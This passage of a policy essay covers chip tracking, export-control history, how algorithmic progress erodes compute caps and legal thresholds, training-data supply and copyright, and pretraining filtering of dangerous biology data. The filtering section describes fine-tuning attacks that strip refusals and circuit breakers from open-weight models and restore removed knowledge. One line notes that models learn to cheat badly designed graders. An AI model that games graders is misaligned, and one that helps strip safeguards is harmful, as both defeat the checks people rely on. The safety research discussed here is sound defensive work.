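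Other hardware checks could give evidence about what chips are doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) suggests that chips occasionally store a short mathematical fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the training run, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the fingerprints match. This could show that a declared run followed agreed limits, which would be useful for a treaty on AI safety. Inspectors would still need to know where all the large groups of chips are.

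How soon most computing power could have such features depends on how fast the total grows. If it multiplies by *g* every year and no old chips retire, the share that has the feature *t* years after it becomes standard is

1 − 1/*g*^*t*.

If every new chip could check its location and the world's stock of AI compute kept tripling each year, as it did in 2025, two-thirds of the stock would have this feature after one year. If the stock grew by only half each year, the share would pass 50% in less than two years. Developing the feature would add to these times. Brass and Aarne think that recent Nvidia chips could perform location checks after a software update, so a basic version could spread within a year or two. A version that resists a determined government would need new circuits, which could easily take two to four years to design and manufacture. Most compute might then have it three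 to six years after the decision to add it, though chips already smuggled into China would never get it.

Nvidia announced on November 30 that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must adopt Fleet Intelligence, software that can track processors for American audits. But visible tracking gives Chinese buyers a reason to choose domestic chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip contained tracking or shutdown functions. Nvidia denied that it did.

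### CoCom, the Cold War precedent

The United States and its allies ran a much longer-lived system of export controls against the Soviet bloc. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, lasted from 1949 until March 1994. By the end it had 17 members, including Japan, Australia and most of NATO. They never signed a treaty. Officials met in Paris and kept common lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and industrial goods with military uses. Important exceptions needed unanimous consent, so one country could stop another's sale.

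Fear of the Soviet Union was the main reason CoCom survived for 45 years. American pressure also helped, since a 1951 law let the United States cut off aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. Western companies also had relatively little trade with the bloc to lose. When European governments complained that the lists of controlled goods were too long, CoCom shortened them in 1954 and again in 1958.

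A National Academies panel estimated in *Balancing the National Interest* (1987) that American export controls cost the country's economy about $9.3 billion in 1985 and reduced employment by about 188,000 jobs that year.

Goods got past the controls through neutral countries, front companies and Soviet spies. The most famous leak came from inside the alliance. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine sold a Leningrad shipyard four large computer-controlled machines for milling submarine propellers, with control systems from Norway's state-owned Kongsberg. The exporters declared them as simpler machines that CoCom allowed. A former employee of a trading company involved in the deal wrote to CoCom in 1985, but the Japanese authorities accepted Toshiba Machine's denial. American officials did not prove the case until 1987, more than four years after the first deliveries.

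American officials said the machines had helped make Soviet submarines quieter, although Soviet designers had begun quieting the submarines before the machines arrived. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. Two Toshiba Machine managers received suspended sentences, Japan strengthened its penalties, and Congress barred the company from US government contracts for three years.

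CoCom delayed Soviet technology without stopping it. The Soviet Union copied IBM's System/360 computers and began producing its versions in the early 1970s, several years after the originals. Poor planning and manufacturing also contributed to that delay. AI chip controls need a similar alliance, but China is a far more important customer than the Soviet Union was. ASML expects to make about 20% of its 2026 revenue there. After CoCom ended, its members helped found the Wassenaar Arrangement, which includes Russia and lets each country decide what to export. Washington therefore has to negotiate with the Netherlands and Japan separately or threaten them with its foreign direct product rule.

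### A monopoly and a license

The refusal to sell EUV machines to China has lasted about as long as the policy has existed, while the H20 restriction lasted three months. Both depend on licenses that a government could grant at any time, so the law does not explain the difference. EUV machines are enormous, ASML makes only a few dozen a year, and customers depend on its engineers to install and maintain them, so smuggling a working one is close to impossible. If the Dutch government allowed sales, Chinese chipmakers would still wait years for delivery, installation and good yields, and a later government could stop the process before they had many chips.

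A reversal that allows sales of finished chips is harder to undo. A data center can start using an H200 soon after it arrives and keep using it for five years or more, and Washington has no practical way to get the chip back. Three months of sales can therefore add to China's computing power for the rest of the decade, while a ban of that length delays purchases by three months. The 18-month ban in the AI OVERWATCH Act would make such a reversal harder, because a president would generally need Congress to repeal the ban. It would expire as early as mid-2028, well before most forecasters expect China to make its own EUV machines.

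## How better algorithms weaken limits on computing power

Export controls and other limits on compute restrict how many operations a developer can perform, but not how much capability it gets from each one. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a given amount of compute yields. Researchers usually describe its growth by saying that the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of g each year. If g is 3, a level of capability that takes 9 × 10^24 training operations to reach this year will take 3 × 10^24 next year and 10^24 the year after.

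Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small model OpenAI released in 2025. The two took about the same amount of compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects. Epoch AI calculates that this amounts to a gain in algorithmic efficiency of 2 to 5 times a year. The term "algorithmic" is slightly misleading, because part of such gains comes from better training data.

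### How long a limit lasts

Suppose that a capability takes R operations to train today, and a rule caps training runs at R/F, which is F times too few. After t years of progress, the same capability takes R/g^t operations. The cap stops blocking it when g^t = F, so the limit lasts

t = ln F / ln g years.

A limit set at a tenth of the computing power a capability needs (F = 10) lasts about 2.1 years if g is 3 and 1.3 years if g is 6. If g is 6, each further tenfold tightening adds another 1.3 years, however much it burdens developers, so a limit with F = 100 lasts 2.6 years. To last ten years at that rate, a limit would have to start about 60 million times below the requirement.

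A cap at today's level of compute would slow progress without stopping it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, and it cites a range of twofold to sixfold a year for algorithmic efficiency. Multiplying the two rates gives the yearly growth in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, freezing compute would remove 47% of that growth if efficiency grows sixfold a year and 59% if it grows threefold.

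*The Closing Window* (2026) also describes how dangerous training runs will eventually fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. A hundred H100 chips, which fit in 13 ordinary servers, can perform about 3.3 × 10^23 operations in 100 days. If better algorithms cut the computation a capability requires by a factor of six each year (g = 6), a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would be within reach of these chips after 3.2 years. At g = 3, it would be within reach after 5.2 years.

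### Where the estimates of g come from

Early estimates came from image recognition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2026 comparison of such estimates, cites a finding that the compute needed for a fixed score on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs, halved every 9 months. For language models, the usual reference became *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found a halving time of about 8 months, or g close to 3.

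The difficulty is that developers were using more compute and better methods at the same time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, separated the two in steps. They first combined results from 38 benchmarks to give 179 models a capability score on one scale. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b,

where k is the return to extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which came in several sizes trained in the same way. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To gain that much from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply it by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

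The result depends heavily on k. One Llama generation implies a g of 4 and another implies 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. Other methods are no more reliable, because few developers disclose their training compute. One calculation mentioned by Epoch AI gave a rate of about 240 million-fold a year, because GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and matched it with a fifth of the compute.

Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of 10 times a year for algorithmic progress, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The forum post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates how fast later models match an earlier one with less compute. A commenter objects that the post's estimate relies on models such as Grok 3 that were easy to beat on efficiency because their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

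| Estimate | g | Limit lasts, F = 10 | Limit lasts, F = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | about 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | about 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess | about 10 | 1 year | 2 years |
| *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | about 60 | 7 months | 13 months |

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in late 2026

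Outsiders had to guess at most of these inputs until AI companies began publishing some of their own figures. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to the 13 models' losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast.

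This does not mean that g is seven times as large, because loss also falls when a developer trains a bigger model for longer, and loss figures alone don't show how much of the drop came from better methods. Cotra and colleagues discuss several explanations and the further data that would help choose between them. They also left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit.

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the code sample is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into pieces. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the anonymous forum user gw thinks the drop is real but mostly due to a backlog. In gw's view, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and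 a lot of unused compute all at once. If so, a forecast of how long a compute limit will last should use the average rate of progress over the slow and fast periods.

Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect a large part of recent progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of four capability measures sped up when reasoning models arrived, and that these models improved two to three times as fast as others. The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer, so if a cap covers only training compute, developers have room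 to substitute compute used for answering.

Kaplan, of Anthropic, writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in AI capabilities, and that outsiders have typically overestimated how much compute Claude models took to train. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for top models. Their training compute rose almost 5,000-fold, far more than the gains the paper attributes to better methods. But if outsiders have overestimated training compute more for recent models than for older ones, studies like this attribute to compute some progress that came from efficiency. Kaplan had better data, but only for Anthropic.

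### Whether a limit on compute also slows algorithms

The simple formula assumes that g stays the same when developers have less compute. This assumption is doubtful because many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, and researchers need compute to find improvements.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption by training small language models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. Most inventions saved less than half the compute. Together, they made a modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the standard type of language network before 2017. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes brought the total to about 76 times, compared with the 2024 study's estimate of 22,000 times.

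Gundlach and colleagues then compared the two designs at different sizes. The transformer, the more modern design, pulled further ahead as compute increased. By Epoch AI's reading, it was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold efficiency gain from the switch to transformers. A better way of dividing compute between model size and data multiplied efficiency by another 3.7. The total gain comes to a factor of 3,360, or about 2.1 times a year, and these two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

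If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from steady new inventions came from two old ones whose benefit grew with compute, and that benefit would stop growing if compute did. A limit with F = 10 would last 3.1 years at g = 2.1. Developers would also have trouble finding another invention as important as the transformer, because its advantage might be barely visible in small experiments. Epoch AI cites an OpenAI researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 and saw many ideas work at small scale and fail at large scale.

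The evidence is thin, however. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude. The study stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Its findings also do not easily explain why capabilities kept improving in a year when, according to Epoch AI, training compute grew little.

Better data may explain some of that. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains multiply to a factor of 44 over six years, or just under 1.9 a year, which fits the finding that progress is slow at small scale. But Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters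 less for large models because poor text does them little harm. A developer with little compute could therefore keep benefiting from better data after its gains from new designs had slowed.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that scale matters but argues that it barely distorts the measure of progress that AI companies probably use. Davidson gives the example of a hypothetical company that trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen by a factor of 3.3. To remove the effect of scale, the company would run its 2026 methods on the 2025 budget. If the old methods need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that result, the true gain is a factor of 2.5. The correction is small because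 the budget only tripled.

With Davidson's numbers, a limit with F = 10 would last 2.5 years instead of 1.9. This estimate is a good guide to freezing compute at its current level. It is a weaker guide to a limit a hundred times lower, because new methods would have to work at a scale nobody designed them for.

The formula can allow for this by adding up the time that efficiency takes to improve at each scale:

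t = ∫ dx / ln g(x), from x = 0 to x = ln F,

where x is the natural logarithm of how far the required compute has fallen. If g is constant, this reduces to the simple formula. Now suppose, purely for illustration, that g is 6 at the frontier and falls by a third with every tenfold reduction in compute, to 4 at a tenth of the scale and 2.7 at a hundredth. A limit with F = 10 then lasts 1.5 years instead of 1.3, which hardly matters. With F = 100 it lasts 3.4 years instead of 2.6, and with F = 10,000 it lasts 13 years instead of 5. So scale dependence mainly helps very strict limits.

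Cutting the compute available for experiments could have a larger effect. In Tadepalli's formula, a tenfold cut in research compute slows software progress to 35% of its previous rate, unless AI systems that do research make up the difference. That would lower g from 6 to 1.9, and a limit with F = 10 would last 3.6 years. But a rule that caps only the size of each training run does not reduce research compute, and may even free chips for experiments. A limit on a developer's total stock of chips slows both training and experiments.

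The effect of a limit also depends on whom it covers. A limit on every developer slows the discovery of new methods everywhere, but if it covers only some, as export controls do, the others keep making discoveries that leak or get published. Restricted developers can also train on the outputs of a stronger model, a technique called distillation. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, distillation preserved 97% of a language model's performance using 3% of the original training compute. The higher estimates of g are therefore more relevant for limits on followers.

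Efficiency gains that developers cannot use under a compute limit build up and become usable when the limit ends. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn of the same problem with caps on pretraining loss in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. If efficiency grows sixfold a year during a two-year limit, a developer that then returns to its old compute budget has 36 times as much effective compute as before the limit. Larsen and colleagues still think a temporary cap can be worthwhile because it gains time.

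### How legal thresholds age

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra safety work. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 count compute differently. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes compute used for anything meant to improve a model before its release, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but does not mention synthetic data. If a company used a large model to write training data for a small one, the compute used to write it would count in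 Europe but might not in California. Neither text specifies whether to add the compute that trained the large model.

A fixed threshold becomes less useful in two ways, because it misses more models with dangerous capabilities and covers more models that are no longer among the most advanced. To keep covering a particular dangerous capability, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold by a factor of g every year. A capability that took 10^25 operations at the end of 2023 would need about 4 × 10^23 three years later at g = 3, and about 5 × 10^22 at g = 6. To cover only the most advanced models, lawmakers would instead have to raise the threshold as leading developers use more compute. Missing dangerous models is the worse problem for safety, though a threshold that was very cautious at the start can still work after algorithms improve somewhat.

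Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 stayed under 10^26 operations, even with reinforcement learning included, as backslashN points out. They therefore fall below California's threshold, although some of them advanced the frontier. Many people had expected the largest models to pass 10^26 operations quickly. In early 2025 Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was below that level but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison 2025).

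SB 53 probably applies to Anthropic, because it covers any developer that has trained at least one frontier model, and a commenter on backslashN's post guesses that Anthropic's largest models used more than the threshold of 10^26 operations. But the law requires a transparency report only for a new frontier model, so a developer can release a highly capable model just below the threshold without one.

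Europe can adjust its threshold more easily than California. The AI Act lets the European Commission change the number without a new law and lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change. In California, a state agency must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

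Lowering a threshold also extends the law to more developers. About 30 H100s can perform 10^23 operations in 100 days, which is within reach of many universities and small companies. The AI Act partly avoids this problem by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold on other grounds, including benchmark results and number of users. SB 53 reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, but only if they have also trained a model above 10^26 operations. A law based only on revenue or research spending would stay effective longer, because better algorithms do not make a company smaller.

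## Training data, from its supply and copyright to filtering

A developer with enough chips and good algorithms still needs text and tasks to train its models on. In 2024, some researchers expected the supply of human writing to limit AI development within a few years. Website owners and publishers have tried to withhold their work or charge for it. Safety researchers have tried to remove only the most dangerous material from the data before training begins.

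### The forecast that text would run out

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which they updated in 2024, estimated how much public text people have written. They counted it in tokens, the pieces into which a model splits text. One token is about 0.8 of an English word. Google's index covers about 250 billion web pages, an average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so the index contains roughly

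250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

The full calculation allows for uncertainty in each number and gives 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10 to 40% of this text is good enough to train on, but developers can reuse the good part several times. After both adjustments, the effective stock was about 400 trillion tokens.

Some of the largest disclosed datasets had about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and datasets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach the effective stock of 400 trillion tokens in ln(400/15) / ln 2.4 ≈ 3.75 years, close to the median forecast of 2028. The full forecast range was 2026 to 2032. These dates would be about a year earlier if developers trained on more text than is optimal for a model's size, which makes the model cheaper to run.

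Villalobos and colleagues thought that developers would probably overcome the shortage. Paying people to write more was unpromising, because ten million people typing full time would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Using private messages and social media posts might have delayed the shortage by a year and a half, but it would have seriously harmed privacy. They thought synthetic data, or text written by AI models, was more promising, and OpenAI's models were already producing about 100 billion words a day.

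### Data that developers make or buy

If developers repeatedly train models on synthetic data from earlier models, the text the models produce can become more uniform and less realistic. Synthetic data works best in mathematics and programming, where a developer can have a model attempt a problem many times and train only on the attempts that pass an automatic check.

Generating synthetic data takes compute, so a limit on compute also limits the supply of synthetic data. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only about 10% of this went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to other uses, including generating synthetic data.

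Developers also buy reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can practice. An environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, with a task such as building a table of revenue by region and a grader that scores the result. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for Epoch AI's newsletter. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, while a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. Tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each.

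Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025. If all of that went to tasks at these prices, it would buy between 500,000 and 5 million. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that training on one task takes about $2,400 of compute, so training on all of them would cost another $1.2–12 billion.

Professionals write and grade many of these tasks. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters offering that rate to civil rights attorneys. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Mercor, a company that supplies such experts, had $614 million in revenue in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from AI model developers. In the blog post *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue estimates total spending on outside data suppliers at roughly $7 billion a year and expects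 it to pass $100 billion by 2030.

According to willdepue, data has become the binding constraint on automating the economy. On this view, models are much better at software than at accounting because programmers publish their work and accountants do not. But the $7 billion spent on data is only about 8% of what OpenAI and Anthropic alone were spending on compute in 2026. If more data were worth more than additional chips, developers would presumably buy more data.

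AI developers may not be able to buy training data fast enough. People in the business told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. Models also learn to cheat badly designed graders, so each task takes many rounds of correction. Data therefore seems to limit how quickly AI improves in particular professions. It has not stopped general progress. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell unusually fast in 2026, the first year in which Villalobos and colleagues thought training text might run out.

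### Websites that turn AI crawlers away

Developers collect web text with crawlers, programs that visit pages and copy them. A site can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, with different rules for each company's crawler, but crawlers can ignore it. A federal judge in New York compared robots.txt to a sign asking people to keep off the grass, and dismissed a claim that OpenAI had illegally bypassed an access control by ignoring the file.

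*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Data Provenance Initiative, examined 14,000 web domains behind three widely used training datasets. About 4,000 were the largest sources and the other 10,000 were a random sample. The study used the Internet Archive's monthly copies from January 2016 to April 2024 to track changes in each site's robots.txt and terms of service.

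Restrictions rose sharply after OpenAI and Google announced names for their AI crawlers in 2023, which let sites block those crawlers specifically. In mid-2023, about 1% of all tokens in the three datasets came from sites that fully blocked at least one major AI developer or web archive. By April 2024, the share was 5–7%. Among the largest sources, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, and among news sites it rose from 3% to nearly 45%.

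These figures overstate how much text developers lost. A site counted as closed if it refused even one of the crawlers. In the largest sources of one dataset, sites with 26% of the tokens refused OpenAI, but sites with only 13% refused Anthropic and sites with only 4% refused Meta. The restrictions also apply only to new visits. One of the three datasets dates from April 2019, and a site that closed in 2024 could not remove its pages from copies that developers already had. Developers mainly lose recent text, above all news.

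Each site owner controls only a tiny part of the web, so a refusal matters only if thousands of others also refuse. Network companies can make it much easier for many sites to do so. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on newly registered sites in July 2025. It also began testing a system that lets sites charge a crawler for each page. In December 2025, its chief executive told Wired that the company had blocked 416 billion requests from AI bots in five months, although many of these were probably repeated attempts.

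Unlike robots.txt, which crawlers can ignore, a network block stops the crawlers it recognizes. A crawler can still disguise itself as an ordinary visitor. Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of doing this in August 2025, which Perplexity disputed. Google's crawler is also hard for sites to block, because the same crawler collects pages for both its search results and its AI-written answers.

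Many large data owners refuse access in order to negotiate payment, and they restore it once a developer signs a deal. In 2024, Reuters reported that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its posts, and the Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's deal with News Corp at more than $250 million over five years.

### Copyright in court

Publishers and authors have also sued developers over past copying. American law allows some copying without permission as fair use. To decide what qualifies, judges consider, among other things, the purpose of the copy and whether it harms the market for the original.

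In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic had not broken the law by training on copyrighted books but had wrongfully acquired millions of them from pirate websites. The law allows damages of up to $150,000 per deliberately infringed work, so the roughly 482,000 books in the case could have cost Anthropic $72 billion. It settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. A judge gave final approval in July 2026, by which time authors or publishers had claimed 91% of the books (Associated Press, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026).

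Days after Alsup's ruling, another California judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case but wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal. His main concern was market dilution, in which large numbers of AI-written books reduce sales of human-written ones even if no AI book copies an original.

The first appeals court to decide whether AI training is fair use ruled against the developer, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports. ROSS Intelligence had trained a legal search tool on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. In September 2026, Judge Montgomery-Reeves, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called it an ordinary copyright case in which ROSS used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Thomson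 Reuters' own, to compete directly with it.

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the Third Circuit for misapplying the rule that copyright does not protect a phrase when there are only a few ways to express the idea. The ruling may not matter much for chatbots. The court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

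The largest undecided cases are those against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York, where publishers claim infringement of 10.8 million works (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026). Both sides have asked the judge to rule without a trial. In October the news publishers argued that neither training on their articles nor retrieving them to answer users' questions is fair use (PayAuthors, *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*, 2026). The Justice Department has sided with the developers and told the judge that training should not expose them to broad liability (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*).

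### A brake or a bill

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was large relative to its budget when it agreed to pay, equaling 37% of the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI says the company spent on training models in 2025. Its costs have since grown sharply. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the company's bill for compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $1.5 billion would cover about two weeks of those costs.

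Anthropic also had a much cheaper way to get books. It bought millions of printed copies, cut off their bindings and scanned them, and Alsup found this legal. Even at $20 each, 482,000 books would cost less than $10 million, not counting the cost of scanning.

At $3,000 per book, a 100,000-word book with about 125,000 tokens costs 2.4 cents per token. Paying that rate for all the text in a dataset of 15 trillion tokens would cost $360 billion. In the New York cases, the usual legal minimum of $750 per work would come to $8.1 billion for 10.8 million works, and the maximum to $1.6 trillion. A judgment near the top of that range could bankrupt OpenAI, but the award would probably be far lower, because only works registered in time qualify for these amounts and a court may count a whole newspaper issue as one work.

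So far, copyright has raised the price of data without slowing leading developers. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and OpenAI has released several generations of models while the case has been pending. Smaller companies are more exposed. ROSS could not pay for the lawsuit against it and shut down in 2021, more than five years before the appeals court ruled.

Even after a decisive ruling against them, developers could license the data they need, rely more on synthetic data, or train in a country with looser rules, such as Japan. Getty Images dropped its main training claim against Stability AI in Britain because it could not show that the training had happened there. Congress could also change the law if a judgment threatened the industry.

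### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Safety filtering removes a small part of the training data to keep a model from learning something specific. It is especially useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests after its main training, but someone with the weights can undo this with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples).

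In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that never learned dangerous biology would be harder to modify. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, filtering the data for some models but not others.

Their filter worked in two stages. A language model first drew up a list of keywords, such as "pathogen," from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. More than 91% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these words to need further checks. A small classifier, trained on examples experts had labeled, then selected which of the remaining documents to remove. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword list had flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

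Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model. It ran on 80 H100s for a day and a half, which would cost less than $10,000 at a rental price of $3 per chip-hour. A larger model trained on the same data would require the same amount of filtering, so filtering would be an even smaller share of its compute.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on harmless facts that people with dangerous expertise would tend to know, to avoid working with dangerous information. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original four-choice test, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. On a harder version, in which the models could not compare the answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on subjects outside biology.

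The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled circuit breaking, a leading safeguard that disrupts a finished model's processing of dangerous material, but it did not restore the knowledge that the filtered models lacked.

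This is still only modest protection against a determined attacker. Each fine-tuning attack took 17 hours on two chips, or roughly $100 of computing, and running it for longer would cost little. Getting the right data may be harder. The study's test and text collections cost more than $200,000 to create, and a collection of truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise.

Filtering is weakest when a user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but none of the safeguards withstood fine-tuning combined with access to the abstracts. An attacker who can find the right paper may not need much help from a model, although a capable model could still explain the paper or combine it with others.

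The study also leaves open how filtering affects larger models, which might work out some missing facts from the science left in their training data. Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing behavior. Other researchers found that removing offensive text from training data sometimes made models easier to trick into producing such text.

### Adoption, and limits on biological data

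O'Brien and colleagues noted that several developers, including Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful pretraining data by mid-2025, but none had disclosed exactly what they removed or how well it worked. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material from the training data of its open-weight gpt-oss models. In August 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment in which filtering cut a model's advantage over random guessing on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by about a third, without noticeably harming its other abilities.

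Some developers of specialized biology models also filter their training data. The Arc Institute, a research organization, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA. Black and colleagues (2025) then restored much of the missing ability by fine-tuning Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans. These genomes were in public databases.

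For this reason, some researchers want to restrict the most dangerous data at its source. In early 2026, a group including Jassi Pannu and Doni Bloomfield proposed in *Science* that governments sort biological data into five levels of risk. Most data would stay open, and the tightest controls would cover new measurements of how changes to a dangerous virus affect traits such as how easily it spreads. There is a precedent in human genetics, where the US National Institutes of Health has long required researchers to apply for access to many patients' data to protect their privacy.

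Such controls would work best for unpublished data. A few specialized laboratories produce these measurements, often with public money, so funding agencies could impose conditions without first persuading the whole field. Restricting data that is already public would achieve much less, because people have copied it.

### Who has to act, and what lasts after release

Developers won't notice website owners refusing crawlers until thousands do it, unless a network company blocks crawlers by default. A few judges can change the price of data for the whole industry, but only after years of litigation. A single training team can filter its data before its next pretraining run without anyone else's permission.

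However, a developer that filters its training data can protect only its own models. If ten developers release capable open-weight models and each has an independent 90% chance of filtering well, the chance that all ten do is about 35% (0.9¹⁰), and an attacker needs only one poorly filtered model. Getting every developer to filter would therefore require a law or shared norm that also covers Chinese developers, who make many of the best open-weight models.

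Once a developer publishes a model's weights, website owners can no longer withdraw what the model learned from their pages. A court can make the developer pay damages or delete its own copy, but it cannot recall the copies that other people have downloaded. The people who have those copies can also remove the model's trained refusals.

Knowledge filtered out of the training data is harder to restore, because every downloaded copy of the model lacks it and an attacker has to find the data and train the model on it. But the developer has to filter before training, and cannot fix an unfiltered model that is already public. As better algorithms make training cheaper, more groups will be able to train their own unfiltered models. Keeping the most dangerous new data out of public databases would also make it harder for them to build models with dangerous knowledge.

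## Researchers, their movement between countries and their collective pressure

Few people know how to design and train a frontier model. OpenAI had roughly 4,000 employees at the end of 2025 and Google DeepMind around 6,000, but many of them sell, support or manage products. The most sought-after group is researchers whose individual work can decide how good a company's models are. Reuters reported in May 2025 that estimates of their number ranged from a few dozen to about a thousand.

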